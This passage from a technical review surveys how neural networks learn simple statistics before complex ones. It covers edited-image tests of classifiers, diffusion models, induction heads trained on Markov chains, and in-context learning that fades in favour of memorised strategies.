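The same order appeared in several convolutional networks, a simple two-layer network and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet-18 pretrained to classify images from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Most of the saddle-to-saddle results in the previous section need small initial weights, but the ResNet-18 started with large and strongly correlated ones.

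Refinetti and colleagues also analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. Its weights first align with m, the difference between the class means, and then move towards C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance matrix within the classes. For example, if the classes differ equally in two uncorrelated features, but the first feature has four times the variance of the second, the neuron initially weights them equally. It later gives the second feature four times the weight of the first. Finally, fourth-order statistics push the weights closer to the best solution.

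The neuron's decision boundary is a straight line throughout training, so the statistics that determine the function become more complex but the function itself does not. Because the neuron has only one set of weights, training overwrites the first rule with the second, whereas the strong mode in the linear network survived. The second rule still depends on the same difference in means.

### Testing on edited and synthetic images

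A network trained on synthetic copies of photographs differs from one trained on the photographs themselves. Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training classifiers on real images and testing them on artificial ones throughout training.

They motivate the expected order with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near one point from its slope, curvature and higher derivatives there. For an input with a single pixel x and mean μ, the average loss is

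E[ℒ(x)] = ℒ(μ) + ½ℒ″(μ)E[(x−μ)²] + ⅙ℒ‴(μ)E[(x−μ)³] + …

Each term of the expansion after the first multiplies a derivative of the loss by a moment of the data, which is the average of some power of the data's difference from its mean. The second moment is the variance. For whole images, the expansion also has terms for combinations of pixels, including their covariances.

If a pixel is 0.2 in half the images and 0.8 in the other half, its second central moment is 0.09 and its fourth is 0.0081. The Taylor expansion of the expected loss divides these by 2 and 24, so if the derivatives are equal, the second-order term is about 133 times larger than the fourth-order one. Whole images have many more combinations of pixels at higher orders, but Belrose and colleagues argue that the divisors grow fast enough to keep those terms small at first. During training, the derivatives can come to match the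 moments, probably in order of increasing complexity. This is a plausibility argument rather than a proof, and it assumes a smooth loss and well-behaved derivatives at the start of training.

The experiments apply the two criteria introduced earlier. To graft the statistics of one class onto images of another, Belrose and colleagues used optimal transport, which finds the edit that changes the images least on average. For one pixel with mean m_P and standard deviation σ_P in the original class, and m_Q and σ_Q in the target class, the Gaussian version of the edit is

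T(x) = m_Q + (σ_Q/σ_P)(x − m_P).

If a pixel has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in bird images, and a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in ship images, a bird pixel of 0.45 becomes 0.7. The full version of this edit uses matrices to match the covariances between pixels as well. Another edit, quantile normalisation, matches the whole distribution of values at each pixel but leaves the relationships between pixels largely intact. A photograph of a Pekinese dog edited this way to have the pixel statistics of goldfish images still clearly shows a dog, but its fur has a reddish tint.

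The test of the second criterion, deleting higher-order structure, used maximum-entropy samples, which are as random as possible given the statistics they must match. Gaussian samples preserve means and covariances. Drawing every pixel independently preserves the distribution at each pixel but almost none of the relationships between pixels.

The main tests used modern convolutional networks (ConvNeXt V2) and vision transformers (Swin V2), trained for 65,536 steps. On CIFAR-10, all the models treated quantile-edited images as members of the target class between roughly steps 16 and 4,096, and the effect peaked at step 512. When the edit also changed the covariances, ConvNeXt assigned over 40% of the images to the target class at its peak, step 1,024, though the edit still failed on many images. Chance is 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would score lower because it would usually choose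 the original class.

Accuracy on the synthetic images peaked earlier and at a lower level when the images preserved only first-order statistics than when they also preserved covariances. Early in training, some models on some datasets classified images with independent pixels more accurately than real images.

Accuracy on artificial images later fell, often to below chance. Model size had very little effect on the learning curves, but the dataset mattered more. Accuracy declined little on MNIST, probably because random images with a digit's means and covariances are recognisable as that digit. On photographs of house numbers, no model ever beat chance on the first-order synthetic images. Belrose and colleagues think this is because colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much that average pixel values give little information about the digit.

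### What the late fall shows

Any good classifier is expected to lose some accuracy on the edited images. The Pekinese with goldfish colours still has the shape of a dog, so a network that recognises shapes should label it a dog. The test counts that label as an error because the answer it marks as correct is "goldfish".

The network could still be using colour as well as shape. Colour may add as much to the goldfish score as it did early in training, while shape now adds more to the dog score. Similarly, a copying head can outweigh a bigram component that hasn't changed.

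The synthetic samples contain no such competing shape. If the early rule still worked on its own, the network should classify them correctly. But most of them look like coloured noise, unlike anything in the training data. Features the network learned later could respond to them unpredictably and outweigh a colour signal that is still present.

Failure on either kind of image is therefore evidence that the network no longer relies on low-order statistics alone, though it may still have that information and use it. Such failure is also consistent with the retention that Kalimeris and colleagues reported, because they tested ordinary images, on which a simple rule and a better one often agree. The edited images were designed to make the two rules disagree.

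A more sensitive test would measure the network's score for each class instead of its final answer. If giving an image of a dog the colours of a goldfish still raised the goldfish score at the end of training, colour would still be contributing. If the score did not rise, a researcher could ablate the components that respond to shape and see whether the effect of colour returned.

Indirect evidence also suggests that early learning affects later learning. Refinetti and colleagues cite Achille and colleagues (2019), who found that certain defects in the images at the start of training, especially in their low-level statistics, had effects that later training could not reverse. This would fit a network that builds on its early rule, but it does not show which parts of that rule the network reuses.

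### Diffusion models and other domains

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images so that it can generate new ones from pure noise. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it performed equally well on real images and on Gaussian samples with the same means and covariances, but after that it performed better on the real images. The same pattern appeared when they trained on photographs of faces.

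Bardone and colleagues report that the diffusion model's performance on the simpler images levelled off later in training, whereas the classifiers got markedly worse on them. Gaussian samples contain no structure beyond means and covariances, so the network could maintain its performance on them only by still using those statistics. This is stronger evidence than the classifier experiments provide that later training does not erase the simpler computation, although different components may have taken it over.

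The difference may be due to the task. A heavily noised photograph is close to Gaussian, so training data that include such photographs always contain inputs for which the early rule is nearly right. The data used to train a classifier on ordinary photographs contain no such noisy inputs.

The order in which diffusion models learn low-order statistics also depends on their architecture. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) shows that fully connected networks first learn the directions in which the data vary most, while convolutional networks quickly learn the structure of small patches.

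OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, may offer a parallel. Biderman, Khan and colleagues note in *Position* that it seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another. Its early predictions resemble the final structure flattened into fewer dimensions, chosen to preserve the most variation. The paper leaves open which theory of simplicity bias, if any, explains this.

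For text, Belrose and colleagues proved that the equivalent statistics are n-gram frequencies, so the same approach can test language models.

### Simple patterns or frequent ones

These experiments show that networks tend to learn low-order statistics first, but simplicity may not be the reason. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues raise the possibility that networks are biased towards patterns that occur often, and that natural data, or the way people collect them, favour patterns that low-order statistics can describe. This could also explain spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. If they are right, a network should learn complex patterns before simple ones when the complex patterns are more common in its training data.

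Photographs have a lot of simple structure. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) discuss a set of pictures of trees, rocks and a stream in which broad variations in brightness were much stronger than fine detail. Neighbouring pixels within an object also tend to be similar, and covariances capture much of this regularity. Batterman and Woodward argue that networks generalise well partly because images have particular kinds of structure, and that learning may fail on data without them.

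The house-number result shows that simplicity alone is not enough to make a network use a pattern, since the networks showed no sign of using average pixel values that did not help them. But the result cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because training does not push a network to learn a useless pattern, however simple or common it is.

A theoretical result from Bardone and colleagues separates covariances from fourth-order statistics better. Every example in their artificial data contains two patterns. Along one direction, the values vary more than usual, which shows up in the covariances. Along the other, the variance is normal but the values tend to fall into two groups, which shows up only in fourth-order statistics.

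With d input dimensions, they prove that a denoiser with a single neuron can find the first direction from about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the two patterns are independent, finding the second direction takes at least about d³ examples. With d = 100, and ignoring constants, about 100 examples are enough for the first direction, while the second needs at least a million. Both patterns are present in every example, so a difference in how often they occur cannot explain the gap.

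The gap can disappear if the patterns are correlated, so that a high value along the first direction makes one of the two groups more likely. The neuron can then find both directions from about d examples, provided its random initial weights have compatible signs. Learning the simple pattern helps the neuron find the complex one, much as learning the early terms of the staircase function helped a network learn the later ones.

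This may be closer to what happens with photographs. Bardone and colleagues note that their diffusion model moved beyond Gaussian statistics far sooner than the result for independent patterns would suggest. They think this is probably because their artificial data isolate the higher-order pattern completely.

The proof shows that the order of a statistic can matter even when frequency does not differ, at least for one neuron and one learning method, but it does not rule out an effect of frequency in real data. Barez and colleagues report that language models go through a long plateau when learning facts, and that this plateau depends on how often different people, places and other entities appear in the training data. For images, a direct test would put a complex pattern in most of the training examples and an equally informative colour cue in only a few, then swap the proportions to see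 whether the network learned the two in the opposite order.

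## Small transformers learning Markov chains

With artificial sequences, researchers can write down the plausible rules in advance and check which one a network is following at each point in training. Photographs contain too many regularities for anyone to list all the rules an image classifier might use. Much of the work on artificial sequences uses Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it.

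### A new chain for every sequence

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences of 100 symbols, mostly with two or three different symbols. Each sequence came from a new Markov chain with random transition probabilities, so 2 might follow 1 nine times in ten in one sequence and once in five in the next. The network therefore has to rely on the current sequence, as in the task of Varre and colleagues.

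If all transition probabilities are equally plausible at the outset, the best estimate of the probability that symbol j follows symbol i is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k),

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far, Nᵢ is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of different symbols. This is an in-context bigram predictor with a correction for small samples. If the sequence contains no transition from i yet, every symbol gets a probability of 1/k.

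In the sequence 1 2 1 2 1, the symbol 1 occurs three times and 2 occurs twice, so an in-context unigram predictor, which ignores the order of the symbols, favours 1 as the next symbol. A bigram predictor considers only what has followed the current symbol, 1. That was 2 both times, so with add-one smoothing the estimate for 2 is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 0.75.

| Strategy | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 |
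|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| In-context unigram | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| In-context bigram | 0.25 | 0.75 |

### From uniform predictions to bigrams

The loss of a two-layer transformer on this task fell quickly, plateaued for a long time, and then fell quickly again. During the plateau, it was about equal to the unigram predictor's loss. Different strategies can have the same loss, so this alone would be weak evidence that the network was using the unigram strategy. Edelman and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each strategy.

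On the example sequence, a network that gave 1 a probability of 0.60 would be 0 bits from the unigram predictor, 0.03 bits from the uniform predictor and 0.40 bits from the bigram predictor. A single sequence like this barely separates the unigram and uniform strategies. Averaging over many sequences separates them better, because many random chains produce one symbol far more often than the other.

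The network began with uniform predictions. During the first drop in the loss, its predictions moved closer to those of both the unigram and bigram predictors, but much closer to the unigram predictor's. During the second drop, its divergence from the bigram predictor fell again while its divergence from the unigram predictor rose. The dynamics were consistent across ten networks with different random seeds.

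This match is stronger evidence of a unigram stage than a similar match on ordinary text would be, because symbol frequencies change at random from one sequence to the next and the network's predictions changed with them. The stage is visible only when the strategies differ enough on the sequences used. With more symbols, Edelman and colleagues had to lengthen the sequences to 200 before the unigram stage showed in the KL divergence, although the loss plateaued with the shorter sequences too.

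Networks with only one attention layer never got past the unigram stage. Training them eight times longer made no notable difference, nor did adding the feedforward layers that usually follow attention or changing how the network represents position. A head in a single layer can attend to a symbol based on its identity and distance, but not based on what came before it.

Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on trigram data, where each symbol depends on the previous two. Networks with three heads per layer, trained on sequences of 200 symbols, went through uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram stages, in that order. Networks with a single head per layer did no better than the bigram predictor.

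### How two layers compute the bigram estimate

The fully trained two-layer networks had a version of the induction circuit that uses every earlier occurrence of the current symbol, not just one. As before, the first layer copies each symbol to the next position, and the second finds the copies that match the current symbol.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
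| Previous symbol, copied by the first layer | none | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Does it match the current symbol, 1? | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The second layer therefore attends to positions 2 and 4 and averages the symbols there, both of which are 2. The output layer turns this average into a prediction. In the sequence 1 2 1 1 2 1, the symbols after the earlier 1s are 2, 1 and 2, so the same process would give 2 a probability of two thirds.

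Attention was even across positions at the start of training and followed this pattern by the end. The unigram strategy doesn't need the pattern, because a head that attends evenly to every position and copies the symbols there already measures how common each symbol is. At the start, the same even attention produces uniform predictions because the network has not yet learned to turn the copied symbols into scores.

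Attention maps don't reliably show when each layer learned its part. Edelman and colleagues point out that the second layer's attention could look very different from its final form even when that layer's weights are nearly final, because the attention also depends on the first layer's output. The second layer could therefore have a matching rule during the unigram stage, even if the first layer was not yet supplying anything useful to match.

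### Why the second layer may form first

To study the order in which the layers learn, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to a simpler model. Each position t in the sequence votes for its own symbol, and the score of symbol i is the sum of the votes from all positions that hold it:

score(i) = Σₜ Σⱼ vⱼ W(current symbol, symbol at t − j + 1), for all t that hold i.

The weights v represent the first layer. They determine how much a vote depends on the symbol at t (v₁), the one before it (v₂), and so on. The matrix W represents the second layer and determines how strongly the current symbol responds to each of these symbols.

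If v₁ is 1, the other values of v are 0 and every entry of W is 1, each position counts once regardless of context, so the model is a unigram predictor. If only v₂ is 1, and W is 1 for matching symbols and 0 otherwise, a position counts only if the symbol before it matches the current symbol, which is the bigram rule without the small-sample correction.

If all entries of W start equal, and so do all values of v, the gradient for v contains almost no information about which earlier symbol matters, because W responds to every symbol in the same way. The gradient favours v₁ simply because every position has a symbol of its own, but the first position has nothing before it, the first two have nothing two places back, and so on.

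The gradient for W is initially more informative than the gradient for v. For chains with two symbols, Edelman and colleagues calculate that the first update raises W's entries for matching symbols about four times as much as its other entries. Once W favours matches, the gradient for v can distinguish between distances, and v₂ is the largest entry of v after the second update. How useful the first layer's gradient is therefore depends on what the second layer has already learned.

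This also suggests how a network could pass through the unigram stage. If W changes slowly, because of the initial weights or a small learning rate, v₁ grows while W is still nearly uniform, which gives the network the weights of the unigram predictor. Edelman and colleagues believe something similar happens in transformers, but the simplified model spent little or no time at the unigram solution. The evidence that the second layer forms first is also less clear in the transformers than in the simplified model.

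One unexpected prediction did hold in both. The calculation implies that v₄, v₆ and other even-numbered weights should grow along with v₂, although the final solution doesn't use them. Looking back three places, as v₄ does, gives a weak version of the right answer both in chains that tend to repeat a symbol and in chains that tend to alternate. Looking back two places helps in repeating chains but hurts in alternating ones, so the effects cancel. Edelman and colleagues found the same odd-distance pattern in the transformer's first layer shortly before the second drop in the loss.

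Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, prove that a simplified two-layer transformer can learn an induction head for Markov chains of any fixed alphabet size, provided the sequences are long enough. They train the first layer before the second, seemingly at odds with the order that Edelman and colleagues derived, but their second layer starts with a weak preference for matching symbols. The first layer's gradient is proportional to the strength of that preference, so the first layer would learn nothing without it.

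Given this start, the proof explains why the first layer learns to attend to the previous symbol. In a Markov chain, information about a symbol can only be lost with distance, so the symbol immediately before it is the most informative. The gradient reflects how informative each symbol is, so attention to the previous symbol grows faster than attention to any other.

In the model that Nichani and colleagues analyse, the second layer attends almost evenly at first, so the model starts out close to an in-context unigram predictor. The outputs hardly change while the first layer learns to find the previous symbol. The loss drops substantially only when training strengthens the second layer. A network whose outputs still match the unigram rule may therefore already contain half of the bigram circuit.

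Training the layers in a fixed order makes such proofs possible but limits what they show about the stages that arise in ordinary training. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to chains in which a symbol depends on several earlier ones. They train the feedforward layer first, then the first attention layer, then the second, mainly to simplify the analysis, and report similar convergence when they train everything at once. Varre and colleagues object that this kind of three-stage procedure, in which heads attend to different symbols from the start, eliminates the progression from shorter to longer n-grams. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) likewise warns that freezing parts of a network can obscure how its heads specialise.

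### Does the unigram stage delay the bigram stage?

In Abbe and colleagues' staircase targets, learning a simple term made the next one much easier to find. Edelman and colleagues suspected that the unigram solution instead makes the bigram solution harder to find. To test this, they varied how useful symbol frequencies were in the training data and evaluated every network on the original mixture of chains.

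The chains in this experiment had two symbols. At one extreme, the next symbol hardly depended on the current one, so the unigram predictor was close to optimal. At the other extreme, the chains were nearly symmetric. For example, 1 might follow 1 with probability 0.9 and follow 2 with probability 0.1. Both symbols are then equally common in the long run, so predicting from their counts is no better than guessing.

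The transformers learned much faster on the symmetric chains, with no long plateau. They kept this advantage on the original test data, where frequencies are informative. The bigram circuit formed sooner when the transformers had no reason to learn the unigram rule first, so it does not require a unigram stage.

It is less certain that the unigram solution caused the delay, because the experiment also changed the strength of the bigram pattern. In the original data, the probability that the next symbol is 1 differs by an average of 0.33 depending on whether the current symbol is 1 or 2. The average difference is about 0.50 in the symmetric chains and about 0.1 at the other extreme. The symmetric chains therefore removed the distraction of the unigram solution but also gave the network a stronger bigram pattern, which could have sped up learning by itself.

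A cleaner comparison would hold the strength of the bigram pattern constant while varying the symbol frequencies. If 1 follows 1 with probability 0.7 and follows 2 with probability 0.3, the two symbols are equally common. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, they still differ by 0.4, but 1 makes up 83% of the sequence. Slower learning on chains of the second type would be better evidence that informative symbol frequencies delay learning of the bigram pattern.

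The gradient calculation gives the distraction hypothesis some independent support. On perfectly symmetric chains, the first update no longer heavily favours v₁, so nothing pushes the simplified model towards the unigram solution. But the calculation also suggests that unequal frequencies help the simplified model, even as they draw v towards the wrong position. In long sequences, most of the early push towards matching symbols in W comes from chains in which one symbol is more common than the other.

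The findings of Abbe and colleagues and of Edelman and colleagues are compatible because the unigram predictor differs from the early terms of a staircase. Those terms identify variables that the later terms need, but the unigram predictor doesn't identify the previous symbol as important. In the simplified model, training even has to reverse the growth of v₁ relative to v₂. Moving from bigrams to trigrams may be more like climbing a staircase, since the trigram circuit still needs a head that finds the previous symbol. Removing the bigram stage would show whether it helps the model learn trigrams faster.

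A plateau can also be long for reasons other than a competing heuristic. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal copying task and found that the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length. They proved that training in this setting is confined to 19 dimensions of the parameter space, and found that three of them accounted for the head's emergence.

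### When the early rule stays useful

In 2023, Bietti and colleagues designed a related task that requires two kinds of knowledge. One fixed Markov chain generates every symbol in every sequence, except those that follow certain trigger symbols. Within a sequence, the same symbol always follows a given trigger, but that symbol varies between sequences. It is as if "met" were always followed by "Vale" in one text and by "Stone" in another, while the other words followed the language's usual statistics.

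The network can store the fixed chain's bigram probabilities, or corpus bigrams, in its parameters, but it has to use the current sequence to find which symbol follows a trigger. Bietti and colleagues found that it learned the corpus bigrams quickly and developed the induction head for in-context bigrams more slowly. Both are bigram rules, so context length can't explain the order. Corpus bigrams are easier to learn because the same probabilities apply in every sequence and the network doesn't need two attention layers to work together.

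This order does not show whether corpus bigrams help or delay copying, because the two apply in different places. The corpus bigrams remain the best predictor wherever no trigger has occurred, so the network has to learn when to override them rather than discard them. In Edelman and colleagues' task, by contrast, the bigram estimate is better than the unigram estimate almost everywhere.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes how the two kinds of knowledge could coexist. The paper constructs a two-layer transformer with an induction head and a feedforward layer that adds the logarithm of each corpus bigram probability to the scores. Because these logarithms are never positive, the paper concludes that the stored knowledge only suppresses unsuitable symbols, but lowering the scores of unlikely symbols has the same effect on the output as raising those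 of likely ones. The stored bigrams contribute to every prediction because the network was designed that way, so the construction is not evidence that training leads to the same arrangement.

### Lower-order estimates in the finished circuit

The induction circuit described above gives 2 a probability of 100% after 1 2 1 2 1, because 2 has followed 1 both times. The best estimate is 75%. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) investigates how trained transformers correct this overestimate, and finds that the circuit can keep using simpler estimates even after it has learned to match the right context.

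Attention converts scores into weights by exponentiating them. Suppose the second layer gives a score of β to each position whose preceding symbol matches the current one, and a score of 0 to the rest. The weights are then proportional to e^β and 1. In the example, leaving out the first position because nothing precedes it, two positions match and hold the symbol 2, while two don't match and hold the symbol 1. The probability of 2 is

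2e^β / (2e^β + 2).

If β is 0, attention is even and the result is 50%, the unigram estimate from these four positions. As β grows, the result approaches the bigram estimate of 100%. At β = ln 3 (about 1.1), the circuit gives the two estimates equal weight, and the result is 75%.

The two rules are thus the ends of a continuous range, and the circuit moves between them as one parameter, β, changes. A researcher looking for a leftover unigram component might find nothing to ablate, because the unigram contribution comes from the induction head's attention to non-matching positions. In the proof by Nichani and colleagues, training raises β only to roughly the logarithm of the sequence length, so the influence of non-matching positions shrinks in longer sequences but never disappears.

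A transformer can reach the same 75% without the unigram estimate if each sequence begins with a special marker. The second layer can always give some attention to this marker, which then adds the same small weight to every symbol. If the marker counts as one extra observation of 1 and one of 2, the probability of 2 is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), as in the formula at the start.

The two methods give different results for the sequence 2 2 2 2 2 1, in which nothing has yet followed 1. A circuit without the marker has no match, so it attends evenly to the other positions and gives 2 a probability of 80%. A circuit that relies on the marker gives 2 a probability of 50%, which is the better prediction if the probabilities after 1 and after 2 are unrelated. Like the circuit without the marker, the limiting model that Chen, Sheen and colleagues derive predicts from overall symbol frequencies when no earlier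 context matches.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested which method transformers learn on sequences drawn from five symbols, where each symbol depends on the previous two. The simpler estimates here come from positions where only one of the two preceding symbols matches, and from positions where neither does.

| Relationship between contexts | Start marker | What the trained networks attended to |
|---|---|---|
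| Unrelated | No | Full and partial matches |
| Unrelated | Yes | Full matches and the marker |
| Similar if they end in the same symbol | Yes | Full and partial matches |

When contexts were unrelated, the networks came close to the best possible predictions with or without the marker. When contexts ending in the same symbol had similar continuations, the networks outperformed every predictor that added a fixed number to the counts. They also gave more weight to partial matches on the most recent symbol, which were more informative. A hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers did as well as the fully trained networks, and a standard transformer showed the same attention pattern.

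A trained network's circuit may still combine lower-order estimates, depending on whether they are useful and whether the network has another way to correct for small samples. In this setting, a simple rule seems to survive more because it remains useful than because the network learned it early. The main experiments compare trained networks and don't track how this combination changes during training, so they don't show whether the networks kept the lower-order estimates from an earlier stage or lost and relearned them.

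### From Markov chains to text

The stages in these experiments are clear partly because of how the data was designed. A Markov chain with two symbols offers few useful strategies, and the gaps between them are large. Text offers many strategies at once, so the stages may blur together, as they can in a linear network with many modes of similar strength. Researchers using KL divergence can also identify only the strategies they thought to include in the comparison.

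Researchers can also make symbol frequencies useless for prediction in a Markov chain by making the chain symmetric, but they can't do the same as easily with word frequencies in text. Even if the unigram solution slows learning on artificial chains, the delay in a language model could be longer, shorter or absent. Edelman and colleagues leave the extension to natural language open, and suggest studying how much simple but incomplete solutions speed up or slow down the formation of more accurate circuits.

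The task of Bietti and colleagues resembles text more closely in one respect, because some of its statistics hold across the whole corpus and others only within a single sequence. D'Angelo and colleagues capture another feature of language by studying related contexts. "A very old" and "an extremely old" are different contexts, but similar words can follow them, so a model that has rarely seen one can learn from the other. If this result carries over to language models, they should keep using short matches after learning to use longer ones, especially where long matches are rare.

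## Experiments in which one strategy displaces another

The lower-order estimates that D'Angelo and colleagues found seem to have persisted because they remained useful. But a network can also stop using a strategy that still gives the right answer on every training example, sometimes replacing it with one that works on fewer inputs.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images, followed by a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label from the current input (in-context learning). Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise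 the labels (in-weights learning).

Both strategies work on the training sequences. To tell them apart, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels in some test sequences with randomly assigned 0s and 1s, so that only in-context learning could beat chance. Accuracy on these sequences rose and later fell, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so its results could not have shown the decline. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

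In-context learning declined more slowly when there were more characters to memorise, while the number of layers had no consistent effect. Moderate weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline altogether. Applying it to the feedforward layers or the image encoder also helped, but applying it to the attention layers alone did not. Earlier work had found that transformers store memorised information mainly in their feedforward layers, so Singh and colleagues suggest that in-context learning fades because it competes with memorised answers for space in the network.

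### A replacement that still reads the context

The 2023 tests could show that in-context learning had disappeared, but not exactly what had replaced it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the disappearance in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. They used 12,800 characters with 20 images each and gave the network two labelled images before the one it had to label.

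Suppose that in training, character A always has the label 24 and character B the label 25. The network now has to label a new image of A. Three strategies give different answers depending on what comes before it:

| Test | Labelled images | In-context learning | Pure recall | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | A: 24, B: 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | A: 0, B: 1 | 0 | 24 | No preference |
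| Swapped labels | A: 25, B: 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Right label, wrong image | C: 24, D: 27 | No preference | 24 | 24 |
| Neither | C: 26, D: 27 | No preference | 24 | No preference |

In the hybrid strategy, the network stores each character's label in its weights but gives that label only if it appears in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, and it eventually took over. By the end of training, the network chose the right label over the other one in 98.7% of the sequences that contained the right label but no image of the character. When the right label was also missing, accuracy was 0.08%, even after much longer training.

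In-context learning and the hybrid strategy coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. When labels were swapped, the network's answers at first matched the labels in the sequence and later matched the memorised pairing.

### The parts the two strategies share

The network's in-context learning used the two-layer induction circuit, with images and labels in place of words. In the hybrid strategy, the second layer still finds a label and copies it to the output, but the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself instead of the image before it. Singh and colleagues think these heads learn to turn a label into a representation of the typical character that goes with it. The second layer could then make the same comparison as in the induction circuit, but with a character learned in training instead of the one in the sequence.

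To test how much the second layer had changed, they combined its final weights with first-layer weights from earlier checkpoints. After the initial stage of training, these combinations behaved almost exactly like the original network at each checkpoint, including when it used in-context learning. When they kept the first layer fixed at one checkpoint and let the second layer vary, the behaviour hardly changed after that point, so the switch took place in the first layer.

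This case combines two of the four fates. The hybrid strategy reuses the second layer of the old circuit, while training overwrites the part of the first layer that made in-context learning possible. But the hybrid strategy can develop without in-context learning. When the researchers stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, and the hybrid strategy developed at much the same pace.

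The hybrid strategy also helped in-context learning emerge, and this effect was more important. Singh and colleagues trained networks on sequences with random labels, which only in-context learning could solve. These networks got stuck on a long plateau, even though in-context learning had emerged quickly when memorisation was also possible. Starting the networks with the second layer of a fully trained hybrid network, and keeping that layer fixed, removed the delay.

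That second layer had once been part of an in-context learning circuit, which could explain why it helped. So the researchers took second layers from a network that had only seen data suited to the hybrid strategy. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences also made in-context learning possible, while earlier and later ones did not. As the hybrid strategy slowly develops, the network apparently forms a component that in-context learning can use before the hybrid strategy is ready.

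### A model of competition and cooperation

Singh and colleagues summarise these interactions in a small mathematical model. If each part of a circuit is a single number whose correct value is 1, the loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ](1 − dbc)² + αa²d².

Here b and c stand for the parts that both strategies share, a for the part that only in-context learning needs, and d for the part that only the hybrid strategy needs. The last term penalises having both a and d, and α sets the strength of this competition. The constant μ sets how much worse in-context learning is in the long run. In the full model the parts are vectors, and d is slower to learn because it has 160 entries, while a has 20.

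If μ = α = 0.1 and training has already found b = c = 1, in-context learning alone (a = 1, d = 0) gives a loss of 0.1, and the hybrid strategy alone (a = 0, d = 1) gives a loss of zero. At the in-context solution, a small increase in d lowers the loss, so training gradually increases d. Once d reaches 1, the first term is zero whatever the value of a, and only the penalty 0.1a² remains, which pushes a to zero.

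In the model, in-context learning can no longer lower the loss once the hybrid strategy is complete, which may explain why it does not come back. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They trained networks on data suited only to the hybrid strategy, then switched to the standard data. In-context learning appeared temporarily when they switched early, but never when they switched late.

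If μ is zero, the advantage goes to the faster strategy. With a = b = c = 1, the first term vanishes and the penalty pushes d to zero instead. In the original data, in-context learning required matching two different drawings of the same character, whereas the hybrid strategy only required linking a drawing to a fixed label. Based on this, the researchers tried to make in-context learning last by changing the data so that the matching image in the sequence was identical to the one the network had to label. In-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a larger, 12-layer network, although the comparison network had not fully lost it by the end of the run.

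### Several strategies in one mixture

In the Markov-chain task of Edelman and colleagues, every sequence came from a new chain, so memorising chains was useless. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues drew every training sequence from a fixed set of chains with ten symbols each. A network could estimate probabilities from the current sequence alone, or work out which memorised chains the sequence resembled and use their probabilities. Both methods could use either symbol frequencies or pairs of symbols, so there were four possible strategies.

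Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four strategies' predictions to the network's own, and the fit was almost perfect. With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from in-context unigrams to in-context bigrams. After about 1,000 steps, it began to shift towards memorised chains identified by their bigrams, a strategy that is better on the training chains but worse on new ones. Although fitted only on training chains, the weights also predicted how the network's errors on new chains would fall and then rise.

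The components of a strategy may remain in use after its weight in this average has fallen. To identify a memorised chain, the network still has to take account of which symbols follow which in the current sequence, so it could be reusing part of the in-context bigram mechanism. The memorisation itself is easier to detect, since Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from feedforward neurons after the network had moved to memorised chains, but not while it was using in-context bigrams.

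### Trading fit against complexity

These results raise the question of why a network would learn the more general strategy at all if memorisation eventually gives a lower loss. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) propose that this happens because the balance between accuracy and simplicity changes during training.

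In one set of experiments, each sequence contains pairs of inputs and outputs related by a hidden set of eight coefficients, with some noise. The training data use only M different sets of coefficients. A network can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that treats any coefficients as possible, or it can memorise the M sets and work out which one fits the sequence. With M between 16 and 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved towards memorisation. With M at 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there.

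Carroll and colleagues borrow their explanation from Bayesian statistics, where, after n examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

nℓ + λ ln n.

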